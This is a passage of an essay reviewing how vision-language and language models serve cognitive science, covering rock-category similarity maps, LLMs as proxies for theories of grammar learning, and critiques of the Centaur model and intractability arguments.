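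The last column comes from an extended model with five more features that help to tell the rocks apart. *Contrasting Exemplar and Prototype Models in a Natural-Science Category Domain* (Nosofsky, Meagher and Kumar, 2020) lists them: holes, greenness, conchoidal fracture (the smoothly curved surface left when obsidian breaks), and porphyritic and pegmatitic texture, which are two patterns of large crystals. Volunteers had rated these features separately. The extended model also gives each dimension its own weight, so it has 16 adjustable numbers instead of three. GPT-4o's lead over the human map then shrinks from 6.0 percentage points to 0.7, and Llama 4 Scout falls slightly behind. So a researcher who already has ratings of the right features gains little from replacing the human map, and the VLM is most useful where nobody has collected those ratings.

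The table also shows that the map with the most human-like axes is not the best at predicting behaviour. Qwen2.5-VL has the highest average match and by far the best match on hue, yet its map does much worse than GPT-4o's in the core GCM. Procrustes analysis stretches each axis before comparing it, so a high correlation shows that the rocks fall in roughly the right places along the axis, not that the axis has the right importance. The GCM adds up differences across all the axes, so its predictions depend on how far each axis spreads the rocks out. Qwen2.5-VL improves greatly in the extended model, where the weights can correct the importance of each axis.

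Some of GPT-4o's advantage over the other VLMs may come from how the researchers recorded its ratings. Whole-number ratings from 1 to 9 leave thousands of pairs tied, while GPT-4o's weighted averages distinguish many of those pairs. Llama 4 Scout gave whole numbers and still beat the human map, so finer ratings are not necessary for good performance.

Sanders and colleagues suggest that VLMs produced more human-like axes than CLIP and ResNet-50 because a VLM receives both pictures at once and can compare them directly, much as a volunteer does. CLIP and ResNet-50 process each picture alone, and the comparison is only a distance measured afterwards. This explanation is plausible, but the models also differ in size and training, so the study does not isolate the effect of comparing pictures together.

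### Why a model's map might beat a human one

Sanders and colleagues propose that the VLMs' ratings predicted people better than people's own ratings did because the VLMs supplied a "denoised" version of human perception. People get tired, disagree with one another, and in this case rated most pairs only once or twice. The group's page at Indiana University also gives less noisy data as the most likely explanation.

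The human ratings were noisy. The eight-dimensional map accounts for only 28% of the variation in individual ratings, but 97% once the ratings are averaged by type of rock. Sanders and Nosofsky also found what look like errors in the map. Their networks' predictions differed from it on the texture of several rocks, and when the researchers looked at the photographs, they saw that some rocks at the smooth end of the map had bumpy or wavy surfaces.

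A smaller study by Nosofsky and colleagues supports the same conclusion. They chose one photograph of each of the 30 types and used ratings from 71 students who had judged every pair, so each average was far more precise. The resulting map agreed better than the map of 360 rocks with separate ratings of all six visible features the researchers checked. For shininess, the correlation was 0.89, compared with 0.81 for the larger map. Some of this improvement could have come from having fewer points, because 30 are easier to rotate into agreement than 360.

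Sanders and colleagues' other evidence is weaker. They cite the replications by Cui and colleagues, in which language models gave cleaner data and larger effects than people. But those effects were often inflated, and ratings can be very consistent without being accurate.

The human map also seems to lack information that people use when they learn to classify rocks. Nosofsky, Sanders and colleagues (2019), in *Model-guided search for optimal natural-science-category training exemplars*, found systematic errors in the GCM's predictions and concluded that the map "systematically underestimates within-category similarities". For example, people may pay little attention to the holes in a piece of pumice when giving a general impression of similarity, but will soon find them useful when learning to recognise pumice. Asking more people for general impressions would reduce the noise, but the map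 still might not reflect the holes. In *Search for the Missing Dimensions* (2020), Nosofsky, Sanders and colleagues added such features to the map and reported "dramatically improved" accounts of several sets of classification data.

Noise, like missing features, can make members of a category look less alike than they should, because random errors in the positions of two points tend to push close neighbours apart. But the results with the five added dimensions suggest that missing features matter too. Adding them improves the fit by 8.6 percentage points for the human map and by only 3.3 for GPT-4o's, as one would expect if GPT-4o's ratings already reflected some of the added features. The extra weights must account for part of the improvement, though.

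More human ratings would help separate these explanations. The 120 igneous rocks form only 7,140 pairs, so about 300 students could together provide 20 ratings of each pair. If a map built from these ratings did as well as GPT-4o's, noise was probably the main problem. If it still did worse, GPT-4o's ratings would seem to contain something missing from the impressions of people who know nothing about rocks.

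GPT-4o may be recognising the types of rock. Nosofsky and colleagues found their photographs through web searches, and a model trained on images and text from the web could easily have learned what pumice looks like. Its training data may even have included some of the same photographs. If GPT-4o recognised two pictures as pumice, it might rate them as more similar than they look, even though the prompt never mentions types of rock. That would pull the members of each category together and correct the human map's known weakness. Sanders and colleagues did not test this possibility.

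People do something similar with familiar objects. *Using drawings and deep neural networks to characterize the building blocks* reports that people who compared sketches of recognisable objects judged them mainly by the objects' categories. The students who rated the rocks had no such categories to use.

GPT-4o's good fit does not rule out this explanation. Much of the variation in the 1,200 proportions may arise because learners chose the right name for a rock more often than any of the nine wrong ones. A map that clustered the rocks by type could account for much of that variation without capturing which photographs confuse people.

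Recognition would matter little to a teacher who only wants to predict which rocks her students will find difficult. It might even improve her predictions, since learning a category can make its members look more alike to people. But a psychologist who wants to know how rocks look to beginners would be using a map that reflects knowledge beginners don't have. She might then credit the GCM with explaining learning that was already partly built into the map.

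The maps also differ in scaling method. Sanders and colleagues used nonmetric MDS for the models' ratings. The human map came from a version that assumes similarity ratings vary linearly with distance, which Nosofsky and colleagues had adopted because nonmetric MDS fitted their sparse ratings poorly. Some of the gap could therefore come from the scaling method rather than the source of the ratings.

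### Evidence beyond rocks

Researchers were using representations from neural networks well before VLMs existed. As Sanders and Nosofsky recount, Peterson and colleagues used features from networks trained to classify images to predict people's similarity judgements, and Battleday, Peterson and Griffiths used such features as input to theories of categorisation. *Capturing human categorization of natural images by combining deep networks* describes the latter project, which grew to more than 500,000 human judgements of 10,000 photographs. A review, *Cognitive Modeling With Representations From Large-Scale Digital Data*, covers the same approach in research on memory search, decision making and conceptual knowledge. It argues that these representations let cognitive models handle natural material, not only artificial stimuli.

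More recent studies collect judgements from a model, as the rock study did. Sanders and colleagues cite a 2024 paper by Marjieh and colleagues on how language models predict people's sensory judgements across six kinds of sensation, such as pitch, loudness and taste. The largest study of this kind is *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models* (Du, Fu and colleagues, 2024). It used 1,854 everyday objects, far too many for a complete set of comparisons, and a task in which the judge sees three objects and picks the odd one out. Someone who picks the hammer from a cat, a dog and a hammer has in effect judged the cat and the dog to be the most similar pair.

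Du and colleagues collected these choices from GPT-3.5, which read descriptions of the objects, and Gemini Pro Vision, which saw pictures. They collected about 4.7 million from each model, less than half a percent of the 1.06 billion possible trios, and compared them with a similar number of human choices. From each set of choices they derived 66 dimensions, many of which had a clear meaning, such as whether something is an animal, a food or a vehicle.

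The researchers tested how well the dimensions summarised each judge's choices by using them to predict further choices by the same judge. Random guessing would be right 33.3% of the time.

| Judge | Accuracy on its own further choices | Estimated ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 56.7% | 65.1% |
| Gemini Pro Vision | 63.4% | 73.8% |
| People | 64.1% | 67.2% |

The ceiling is below 100% because judges do not always make the same choice when they see the same trio again. These figures show that the models' choices were orderly enough to map, but not how often the models agreed with people, since each row uses only one judge's choices.

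The human and model maps had much in common, but some human dimensions, including those for white, red, black and tubular things, had no counterpart in the models' maps. The models also had dimensions that people lacked, such as frozen treats and headwear. Du and colleagues tested early models, so newer ones may do better. But GPT-4o's map of the rocks was also weakest on colour, so a researcher studying a category that depends on colour should check the colour axis before relying on a model's map.

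The same study provides better evidence that asking for judgements works. For one small VLM, similarities based on its odd-one-out choices correlated with human similarities at 0.70, while distances between its internal representations correlated at only 0.42. Because both measures came from the same model, differences in training cannot explain the gap. For Llama 3.1, which handles only text, the two correlations were almost equal, at 0.51 and 0.49.

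Descriptions preserve much of what makes scenes similar, so a model trained largely on text can be useful for judging how things look. Simkova, Doerig and colleagues (2025), in *Representations in vision and language converge in a shared, multidimensional space*, had 63 people arrange 100 photographs by similarity and, in a separate session, arrange one-sentence captions of the same photographs. The two average arrangements correlated at 0.78. Between individuals the correlation was only 0.16, so the shared structure becomes clear mainly after averaging over many people. Bavaresco, Klarić and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Linguistic Representations Good Models of High-Level Visual Perception*, had vision-language models write captions for photographs and gave only those captions to text models. The text models' representations matched human judgements of the photographs' similarity better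 than the features of vision-only models did.

These studies used varied everyday scenes, where a caption such as "a train in the countryside" separates one picture from most others. A one-line caption would be much less useful for distinguishing twelve photographs of granite. The rock study is a harder test because the model has to judge fine differences among similar objects.

A language model processes text in a series of layers, so a researcher who takes representations directly from inside the model must choose which layer to use. Singh and Chopra (2026), in *Geometry of Human Perceptual Domains Emerges Transiently in LLM Representations*, examined text-only models layer by layer for the geometry of domains such as colour, pitch and taste. As the title indicates, this geometry is present for only part of the way through the layers. A researcher who picks the wrong layer could therefore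 miss a similarity structure that the model contains. If the researcher instead tries every layer and reports the best, fresh data are needed to show that the result was not luck.

VLMs also fail at some perceptual tasks that look simple. People judge the slant of a surface partly from its texture, and their errors vary smoothly and predictably. Zhang, Golovanevsky and colleagues (2026), in *Anchored, Not Graded*, found that VLMs fail at this task. A VLM would therefore be a poor source of representations for a theory of how people see depth, even if it does well with rocks. The format of the question also matters. Savietto, Campbell and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models*, note that VLMs can fail to find the most similar objects when distracting ones are present. Showing two pictures at a time avoids this difficulty but requires a comparison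 of every pair, which is practical to collect from a model but not from volunteers.

### When the map affects which theory wins

Proxies are scientifically attractive mainly because they leave a theory open to testing. Nosofsky and colleagues used the rocks to compare the GCM with a rival theory, in which people remember only a prototype, or average member, of each category. They taught people ten types of rock from nine examples each, then tested them on unfamiliar photographs. Some were altered copies of the training rocks, with a different outline, brightness and orientation. These copies were about as far from the category averages as the other new photographs, so the prototype theory predicted no particular advantage for them. The GCM did predict an advantage, because each copy closely resembled a remembered example. People classified the copies more accurately than the other new photographs,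 both immediately and a week later.

That result does not depend much on the details of the map, but comparisons that rely on overall fit can depend on them heavily. Battleday, Peterson and Griffiths found that prototype models did as well as the GCM or better when the inputs were features from neural networks. Nosofsky and colleagues question whether people use the features found in the late layers of such a network. They also point out that the successful prototype models had distance formulas with ten times as many adjustable parameters, and that nobody knows which examples people learned everyday categories from. The two projects differed in too many ways to show which difference mattered, but researchers who supply inaccurate representations can end up rejecting a correct theory.

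A researcher can guard against this by trying several maps. *Visual Similarity in Adult Word Extension and Artificial Word Learning* measured similarity in ten ways, using eight trained vision models, an untrained network and the raw pixels of the images. The last two serve as controls because neither has learned anything about objects. If a theory outperforms its rivals with most of the trained models' maps, and with a human map for at least a small part of the collection, the result probably does not depend on the quirks of one model. If it does so only with GPT-4o's map, the result reflects GPT-4o at least as much as it reflects people.

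## Using a model as a stand-in for a theory that has not been built

In the rock study, a model supplied one part of a theory that psychologists had already tested on people. Some linguists use models differently, to show what a theory could achieve before anyone has written it down. They train a model on text, see which rules of grammar it picks up, and take the result as a sign of what the unwritten theory would learn. Ziv and colleagues call this the Proxy View.

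The underlying dispute is about how children learn grammar. To turn "The dog that is barking can swim" into a question, English speakers move "can" to the front to get "Can the dog that is barking swim?" A child could instead guess that the first auxiliary verb moves, which would give "Is the dog that barking can swim?" Both rules work for simple sentences, and children rarely hear the complicated ones that would show which rule is right. Yet they seem to learn the right one. Noam Chomsky and the generative linguists who followed him infer that children are born with a bias towards rules that depend on a sentence's structure. This is an argument from the poverty of the stimulus, meaning that what children hear is not enough to explain what they come to know.

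### Three kinds of theory

Ziv and colleagues describe generative grammar as having strong built-in biases that make human-like languages easy to learn and many others hard or impossible. A rival view, which they call the LLM Theory, treats the language model as the theory of human language. Steven Piantadosi defended it in his 2023 paper "Modern language models refute Chomsky's approach to language". Supporters of the Proxy View instead use the LLM as a stand-in for a third theory, one less biased towards particular grammars than Chomsky's but also very different from an LLM. Ziv and colleagues suspect that several researchers who cite LLMs against Chomsky hold this view, but none of them has specified the theory.

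Ziv and colleagues reject the LLM Theory for three reasons. One is that it does not distinguish competence (what a speaker knows) from performance (what she manages in practice). "The letter that the clerk that the mayor hired lost turned up" is grammatical, but most people stumble over it. Linguists usually attribute this to limits on working memory, which explains why each further layer makes such sentences harder. Ziv and colleagues see no reason to think that extra time or memory would change how an LLM handles them. This objection is weaker for newer models that reason at length before answering, since extra time can change their answers.

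LLMs also provide probabilities, and a probable sentence is not necessarily grammatical. People often say things like "The labels on the jar is faded", which is ungrammatical, while the sentence about the letter is grammatical but very unlikely. Ziv and colleagues allow that research on the inner workings of LLMs might eventually find a notion of grammatical correctness separate from probability.

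Their remaining objection is about how LLMs learn. Almost every language that linguists have studied closely has rules based on structure, and a generative theory explains this by the biases children are born with. LLMs have no obvious counterpart to those biases, and they need far more data. In *Why Linguistics Will Thrive in the 21st Century*, a reply to Piantadosi, Kodner, Payne and Heinz estimate that a child is exposed to at most about ten million words a year, while GPT-3 learned from 300 billion.

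A neutral theory might escape all these objections, although that is easy to claim for a theory without details. Its supporters still have to answer the argument from the poverty of the stimulus. Even a fully specified theory can be too hard to run on everything a child hears. An LLM can stand in for the theory because it can be trained on a similar amount of text and also lacks the biases that generative linguists consider necessary. If the LLM learns the pattern anyway, a learner of the kind the neutral theory describes might learn it too.

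### The test on child-sized data

Ziv and colleagues tried this with eight models. They converted training data into years of human experience by assuming that a child hears 30,000 words a day.

| Model | Training data (words or word pieces) | Human equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Two models trained on speech to children | 8.6 million | 10 months |
| BabyLM, small | 10 million | 1 year |
| Wikipedia model | 90 million | 8 years |
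| BabyLM, large | 100 million | 9 years |
| BERT | about 3.5 billion | 320 years |
| GPT-2 | about 8 billion | 730 years |
| Llama 3.2 3B | about 9 trillion | 821,250 years |

The smaller models matter most for the argument about children. BERT and GPT-2 were included to allow for the possibility that LLMs are reasonable stand-ins but learn slowly, and Llama was included to test whether this kind of model can learn the patterns at all.

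All three patterns involve questions in which a phrase such as "who" or "which book" has moved to the front and left a gap where it would normally stand. Linguists call the moved phrase the filler. In "Which book did Mary read last week?", the filler is "which book" and the gap follows "read".

- **Across-the-board movement.** A filler can leave a gap in both halves of a pair joined by "and", but not in only one. "Which boy did you say that Kim hated and that Mary loved yesterday?" is fine, but putting "Ann" after "loved" ruins it.
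- **Parasitic gaps.** In "I know who John's talking to is going to annoy soon", the same person is missing after "talking to" and after "annoy". The first gap is acceptable only because of the second, so "annoy you soon" is wrong.
- **That-trace effects.** "Who did you say loves Sue?" is fine, but "Who did you say that loves Sue?" is not. English speakers accept "that" when the gap is the object, as in "Who did you say that Sue loves?"

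Children hear especially little evidence for the last pattern. Ziv and colleagues cite a set of 11,308 utterances to children in which a question word moved out of a clause beginning with "that" only twice, and never from the subject position. A child could therefore learn little from never hearing the wrong version, because she would hardly ever hear the right one either.

Ziv and colleagues gave each model the beginning of a sentence and compared the probabilities of a correct and an incorrect next word, such as "soon" and "you" after "annoy". They also gave BERT and the BabyLMs the words that followed. A model passed an item if it gave the correct word a higher probability by any margin, a criterion they call extremely lenient. Even so, on samples of 10,000 pairs for each pattern, every model except Llama favoured the incorrect version most of the time. Ziv and colleagues concluded that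 these models give no reason to think a neutral theory would learn the patterns from what a child hears.

### Was the criterion really lenient?

The criterion accepts a small margin, but it doesn't account for how common the two words are. "You" is much more common than "soon" after almost any verb, so a model could have learned that a gap belongs there and still give "you" the higher probability.

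Pistotti, Brown and Witbrock (2025), in *Exploring Gaps in the APS*, measured this handicap in Lan and colleagues' earlier set of parasitic-gap sentences, on which the Ziv test builds. They used surprisal, the negative base-2 logarithm of a word's probability, so each extra bit means the word is half as likely. For GPT-2, the words that fill the gap and the words that follow it differed by about 11.5 bits on average, whether or not the sentence called for a gap. A difference of that size makes one word nearly 3,000 times as likely as the other. The that-trace test may have a similar problem because it compares nouns with verbs, including very common verbs such as "are" and "have".

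One remedy is to test whether a filler such as "who" reduces the preference for "you". In one of Lan and colleagues' items, GPT-2 favoured "you" over "soon" by 18.8 bits with "who" and by 17.6 bits in a version with "that" and no gaps. The filler increased the preference, so GPT-2 fails this item even with this correction. Across the whole set, it passes 69% of items on the corrected measure and under 6% on the uncorrected one.

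Some of the original sentences were also ambiguous, since "John's talking to" can mean "John is talking to". In a companion paper, *Evaluating The Impact of Stimulus Quality in Investigations of LLM Language Performance* (2025), the same researchers removed those sentences, but the uncorrected score rose only to 7%. They then wrote new ones, such as "The investigators know who the story about is likely to damage severely". On 33 of these, GPT-2 passed 88% on the corrected measure and 52% on the uncorrected one. The 52% is no better than chance. Part of the gain may have come from replacing "you" with less predictable phrases such as "the campaign".

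Their most informative comparison changes only "who" to "that" and measures how surprising the same later words are to GPT-2. In "The investigators know who the story about is likely to damage the campaign", the filler "who" already has one gap, after "about". If one gap were enough for GPT-2, "the campaign" would be no more surprising with "who" than with "that". But the measured words were 1.3 bits more surprising with "who", on average across the items, so GPT-2 apparently still predicted a second gap. The effect was 4.2 bits when the sentence had no gaps.

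GPT-2 therefore handles parasitic gaps better than the original test suggested. *Grammaticality Judgments in Humans and Language Models* (2025) reports near-perfect performance on English parasitic gaps by GPT-4, a much larger model. Ziv and colleagues acknowledge that recent versions of ChatGPT seem to handle that-trace effects too, and suggest that these models may have been trained on linguistics papers about them. But neither result shows what a model can learn from a childhood's worth of language, since even GPT-2 was trained on the equivalent of 730 years' worth.

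### What small models do learn

The best evidence at the right scale comes from Yang, Bisazza and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument*. They trained models on 10 to 100 million words, mostly transcribed speech and simple writing. They filtered the smaller collections to remove sentences that directly demonstrate the rules they planned to test, so a model could learn those rules only from indirect evidence.

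They tested four rules, none of them among Ziv and colleagues' three. The first is the question rule from the example about the dog. The second concerns islands, which are parts of a sentence that a question word cannot be moved out of ("What did the girl see whether he likes?"). The third, binding, determines whom "herself" can refer to, and the fourth forbids "Who do you wanna laugh?" Guessing would score 50%. For comparison, the table includes a model that predicts each word from the four before it, using only counts of short word sequences.

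| Rule | Transformer, 10 million words | Word-counting model, 10 million words | Transformer, 100 million words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Islands | 68% | 58% | 82% |
| Questions | 56% | 61% | 52% |
| Binding | 53% | 45% | 73% |
| "Wanna" | 78% | 77% | 92% |

Yang and colleagues emphasise that the transformers, the type of neural network behind most current language models, beat chance on all four rules with only 10 million words. They see this as a challenge to the claim that such knowledge requires innate syntax. But the word-counting model did about as well on "wanna" and better on questions, so a model can succeed on those two without grasping structure. The result for islands is more convincing. On the question rule, the classic example in this debate, the transformers were still near chance at 100 million words, whereas children in one study got 80% right by about age five. The tests for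 children and models differ, so the figures are only roughly comparable.

Yang and colleagues also built three kinds of bias into small transformers, including one that directs attention along the grammatical structure of the sentence. The biases improved scores on general grammar tests but did not consistently help with the four rules.

Scores like these show what a model predicts but not whether it uses one general rule or many small ones. Desai and Nair (2026), in *Filling in the Mechanisms*, investigated this in a model trained on BabyLM's 100 million words. They searched its internal activity for a pattern that marks the presence of a filler, then inserted that pattern while the model processed a sentence without one. If the model then predicts a gap, the pattern affects its predictions and is not just a by-product. They found signs that questions share such a mechanism with sentences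 like "The author, the teacher liked", which are very rare in speech to children. But the mechanism also depended on the particular words, and the model needed far more data than children, who show sensitivity to these dependencies by about 18 months. Desai and Nair conclude that learners need some biases specific to language.

Comparing the timing of learning is also difficult because a model's apparent stages of development may only reflect the order of its training data, as Shah and Varma (2025) warn in *The potential – and the pitfalls*.

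A future model that learned all these rules from ten million words would support a neutral theory only if the model was itself neutral, and Kodner and colleagues doubt that such models are. They cite an experiment in which researchers trained several networks on examples that fitted both a structural rule and a word-order rule. Transformers learned the structural rule and some other designs learned the word-order rule, so the designs evidently had different biases. They also cite mathematical results showing that no learner can acquire every possible pattern from a feasible amount of data. Any model that learned quickly would therefore have to favour some patterns, and they ask how this would differ from the innate grammar that Piantadosi rejects. One answer is that a bias can be useful without being specific to language. A general preference for nested structure might help with planning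 a meal as well as with forming a question, and such a bias would still be a substantial departure from Chomsky's view.

### Languages that nobody speaks

The Proxy View can also be tested on the range of human languages. For example, no known language forms its plural by reversing the sentence. Generative linguists attribute such absences partly to innate biases. If languages with such rules were also harder for LLMs to learn, more general features of learning might explain their absence.

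Chomsky and two colleagues wrote in 2023 that LLMs learn possible and impossible languages equally easily. Kallini and colleagues tested this in 2024 by training GPT-2 on English and on altered versions of English, and found that the model learned English most efficiently. They measured learning by perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better.

Ziv and colleagues extended the experiment to Italian, Russian and Hebrew, though they did not apply every alteration to all four languages. The examples here are in English.

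| Alteration of "The tired cat slept on the mat" | Result | Was the real language easier? |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse everything after a random point | The tired cat mat the on slept | Yes, in all three languages tested |
| Reverse the whole sentence | Mat the on slept cat tired the | Not in Italian |
| Swap the first and third words | Cat tired the slept on the mat | No, in all four languages |
| Put a marker three words after the verb, not right after it | The tired cat slept on the mat *v* | Yes, in all three languages tested |

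Differences between real languages were often larger than these effects. Normal English was harder for the model than fully reversed Italian, Russian or Hebrew. Ziv and colleagues conclude that the method does not support the Proxy View, except possibly in the case of partial reversal. Based on both sets of experiments, they write that "current LLMs do nothing to suggest changes to linguistic theory".

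A larger follow-up, Ziv, Lan and Chemla's *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally* (2025), supports the same conclusion. They trained GPT-2 on nine languages and six altered versions of each. The real language was easier to learn in 28 of the 54 comparisons, close to the 27 expected by chance. That count ignores the size of each difference, and swapping two words changes so little that a near tie is unsurprising. Ziv and colleagues also prepared the text and trained the models somewhat differently from Kallini and colleagues, and they acknowledge that this might explain the different results. They add that a method for explaining the world's languages should not depend on such details. By contrast, *Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition* (2026) found a clear advantage for natural language over full reversal, but it used only one training run per language.

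The choice of altered languages matters a lot. Reversing a sentence loses no information, so a perfect predictor would reach the same perplexity in both directions, and any difference must come from how the model learns. Shuffling words at random loses information, so every learner will do worse. Bowers and Mitchell (2025), in *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language*, object that the hardest languages in the Kallini study were of this kind or nearly so. One had randomly shuffled words, and another used a different arbitrary order for each sentence length. Bowers and Mitchell consider it decisive that GPT-2 learned several others almost as easily as English, because a good model of human learning should struggle with *every* language that people cannot learn.

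That standard is reasonable for the LLM Theory but too strict for the Proxy View, which requires only that ease of learning explain part of the pattern. Communication and historical accident also shape languages, and Ziv and colleagues note that small differences in ease of learning could grow over generations. It is also uncertain which altered languages people could not learn. Ziv and colleagues say that linguists do not consider full reversal impossible for humans.

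Richard Futrell and Kyle Mahowald, whom Bowers and Mitchell are answering, think the same studies show that transformers have "inductive biases that align with human language". Kallini and Potts (2025), in *Language models as tools for investigating the distinction between possible and impossible natural languages*, acknowledge that some results are mixed but propose using the failures. Researchers would vary a model's design, data and training goal to look for versions that separate possible languages from impossible ones more sharply. Kallini and Potts suggest, for instance, limiting the mechanisms that let a model connect distant words. If such a limit made many unnatural languages harder to learn, it would be a specific hypothesis about human learning. This seems more promising than asking whether GPT-2 happens to share our biases, and it would begin to supply the details that the Proxy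 View lacks.

### Two jobs called "proxy"

Sanders and colleagues cite Ziv and colleagues' paper for the claim that a model can be useful to a theory of mind without being one. The paper does discuss models that are useful without being theories, but it never uses a model to supply input to an existing theory, and it reaches a negative conclusion about proxies. That conclusion matters little for the rock study, where the map only has to put the rocks in useful positions.

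A model used as a proxy for an unbuilt theory has to succeed and fail where the theory would. Suppose a linguist thinks there is a 50% chance that her unwritten theory could learn parasitic gaps from child-sized data, and then a model learns them. If such models succeed 80% of the time when the theory would and 20% when it wouldn't, her confidence should rise to 80%. If the figures are 60% and 50%, it should rise only to about 55%, and a failure should lower it only to about 44%. Ziv and colleagues' negative results are therefore weak evidence against a neutral theory, just as positive results would be weak evidence for one.

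Estimating those percentages requires a theory to compare with the model. Sanders and colleagues could check their map's predictions against people's answers, but a linguist would first have to write down her theory in enough detail to run it on small artificial languages. If the model and the theory learned the same languages and failed to learn the same ones, she would have some reason to trust the model on a corpus too large to run the theory on.

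## The objection that prediction is not explanation

The linguists who use a model in place of a theory hope to write the theory down eventually, but many psychologists doubt that Centaur brings anyone closer to a theory, however well it predicts.

In *Centaur: A model without a theory*, Bowers, Puebla and colleagues (2025) praise Psych-101 as a resource but object that Centaur was never severely tested. A test is severe if a model would probably fail it unless the claim about the model were true. Predicting the choices of new participants in a familiar gambling game is not a severe test of human-like thinking, because a model that had learned only statistical patterns in gamblers' choices would pass. An average score over thousands of ordinary trials can also hide failures on the few trials where psychological theories disagree.

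They also object that Centaur lacks the most basic limits of human cognition. *Researchers claim their AI model simulates the human mind*, a 2025 news story in *Science*, describes two of their tests. Centaur could recall up to 256 digits, while people usually recall about seven. It could be prompted to respond in 1 millisecond, far faster than anyone can press a button.

Both tests are easy to describe in words, so the results are strong evidence against the claim that Centaur can simulate "any experiment expressible in natural language". They are weaker evidence against its predictions in experiments like those it was trained on. Prospect theory also has no memory limit, but this doesn't count against it because it isn't meant to simulate memory tests.

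If Psych-101 included enough memory tests of this kind, Centaur would presumably learn to make mistakes after about seven digits. But all 256 digits would still be in its prompt, and it would only have learned when people forget, whereas a theory of memory should explain why they forget. Bowers and colleagues raise this as their third objection, that it is unclear what psychologists would have learned even if Centaur behaved like a person in such tests.

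### Behaviour without cognition

Orr, Cranford and colleagues argue in *Not Even Wrong* (2025) that Centaur leads away from a theory of the mind and towards "a unified model of behavior *sans* cognition". They prefer cognitive architectures such as Soar and ACT-R. These computer systems specify mechanisms, such as those for storing and retrieving memories, and use the same ones across many tasks. Binz and colleagues did not include any cognitive architectures in their comparisons.

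Theories built on mechanisms rule out some results. Orr and colleagues point out that no serious theory allows memories to become easier to retrieve over time, or memory to be better for longer lists. They argue that Centaur could reproduce either pattern, because a transformer can fit almost any data with statistical regularities. A good score may not require special training on psychology experiments. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* reports tests in which Llama Maverick, a general-purpose model from Meta, scored so close to Centaur that the difference could have been due to chance.

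Orr and colleagues did not test whether Centaur would learn impossible psychology as easily as real psychology. Researchers could test this by reversing some of the effects in Psych-101 and retraining the model, much as linguists trained GPT-2 on reversed English. If Centaur learned the reversed data just as easily, its success on the real data would reveal little about what makes human minds distinctive.

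Orr and colleagues also note that Centaur has 7,000 parameters for every choice it learned from. But Binz and colleagues trained only the small set of added parameters, about ten per choice, so the model was less free to fit the data than the first ratio implies. Memorising those choices also would not have helped Centaur predict new participants' choices.

A more interesting objection is that Centaur works from text descriptions of the tasks people did. In one Psych-101 experiment, volunteers had to press a button when they saw one colour on a screen and do nothing when they saw the other. Centaur received lines of text that named the colour, the button and, if the volunteer pressed it, a response time such as 753 milliseconds. Any response time Centaur gives is therefore predicted text, not the time it took to respond, which helps explain how it could "respond" in a millisecond. Orr and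 colleagues point out that nobody has given people the text version to see whether they behave as they did in the original experiment.

Their title borrows the phrase "not even wrong" from the physicist Wolfgang Pauli. They ask what would be refuted if Centaur's predictions failed. The fault could lie in the training data, the fine-tuning, the transformer design or any of the parameters, and none of these is a claim about the mind. They even wonder whether a transformer could make substantially incorrect predictions. The 256 digits show that it can, but psychologists can't tell from that failure which idea about memory to give up. By contrast, if people had classified the altered copies of rocks no better than other new photographs, psychologists would have had a reason to doubt that people rely on remembered examples.

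### Can anyone learn a human-like model from behaviour?

Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) make a stronger claim in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*. They say they have proved that learning a human-like model from observations is intractable, meaning possible in principle but infeasible in practice.

They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, with perfect data. She can collect as many examples as she likes, each pairing a situation with something a person might do in it. She can use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet. Her task is to find a program under a fixed length that behaves somewhat like people, and she knows such a program exists.

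The standard for success is very low:

share of situations where the program's response is human-like ≥ share expected from random choice + a small margin

Suppose there are ten possible responses to every situation, and people might give two of them. Random choice would produce a human-like response 20% of the time, so Ingenia's program has to do only slightly better than 20%. The margin may shrink as situations become more complex, though not too quickly. Her method for finding such a program needs only a reasonable chance of success.

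According to the theorem, no method can meet this standard in a feasible amount of time as the situations become more complex. "Feasible" means that the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of a situation's description. If that length rises from 10 to 100, a method whose time grows with the square of the length takes 100 times as long, while one whose time doubles with every added unit takes about 10²⁷ times as long. The theorem relies on the standard assumption that no fast method exists for a large class of problems known as NP-hard.

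The proof uses a puzzle called Perfect-vs-Chance. The solver receives examples of inputs with yes-or-no outputs and a guarantee that either some short, fast program predicts every output or no short program does noticeably better than a coin toss. Shuichi Hirahara's 2022 work implies that telling these cases apart is intractable. If Ingenia had a fast method, the solver could run it on the examples several times and test the resulting programs on new ones. The first case would be true if any program clearly beat a coin toss, and the second would almost certainly be true if none did. Her method would therefore make an intractable puzzle tractable, so she cannot have one.

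Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI system made in the near future is at best a "decoy" that fails to capture human behaviour even approximately. They think anyone who finds a model very human-like is not testing it critically enough.

*Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (Guerzhoy, 2024) identifies a gap between the proof and this conclusion. Ingenia's examples are supposed to come from people, but the proof allows them to come from any source that a computer can sample efficiently, including one that scrambles its outputs with a cryptographic function. The proof therefore shows that no fast method can learn from *every* such source. Ingenia needs a method that works only for human behaviour, which has a great deal of structure that the method might exploit.

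Guerzhoy adds that the same proof would show that computers cannot learn to classify photographs in the standard ImageNet collection, although they have done so for years. It would even show that they cannot learn to tell bright images from dark ones. This seems a decisive objection to applying the theorem to people. It doesn't establish that learning human behaviour is feasible, and Guerzhoy does not claim that it does.

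If the theorem did apply to people, it would rule out even approximately human-like models, because it rules out anything that reliably beats random choice by more than a negligible margin. It would not rule out models that are useful only in particular situations. Van Rooij and colleagues allow that learning may be practical in very simple situations, and a choice between two slot machines is very simple.

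They also argue that even if researchers could feasibly model each piece of the mind, nobody could feasibly assemble the pieces into a model of the whole. If they are right, working piece by piece would not produce a unified model of cognition, but a psychologist who only wants to predict choices between two products needs just one piece. The argument also applies to models of broad capacities such as language or reasoning, which van Rooij and colleagues consider too open-ended to treat as small pieces.

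Psychologists face a similar difficulty. *intractability in cognitive science further problems for mechanism* (2025), a blog post, summarises work by Rich and colleagues on a fictional scientist called Dr Conjectura, who tries to infer cognitive processes from behaviour and background knowledge, a problem that is also intractable. Van Rooij and colleagues cite this work and conclude that building theories has to be slow. But if the problem is intractable for both psychologists and machines, intractability is no reason to prefer the GCM to Centaur. A better reason is that the GCM, unlike Centaur, offers an explanation.

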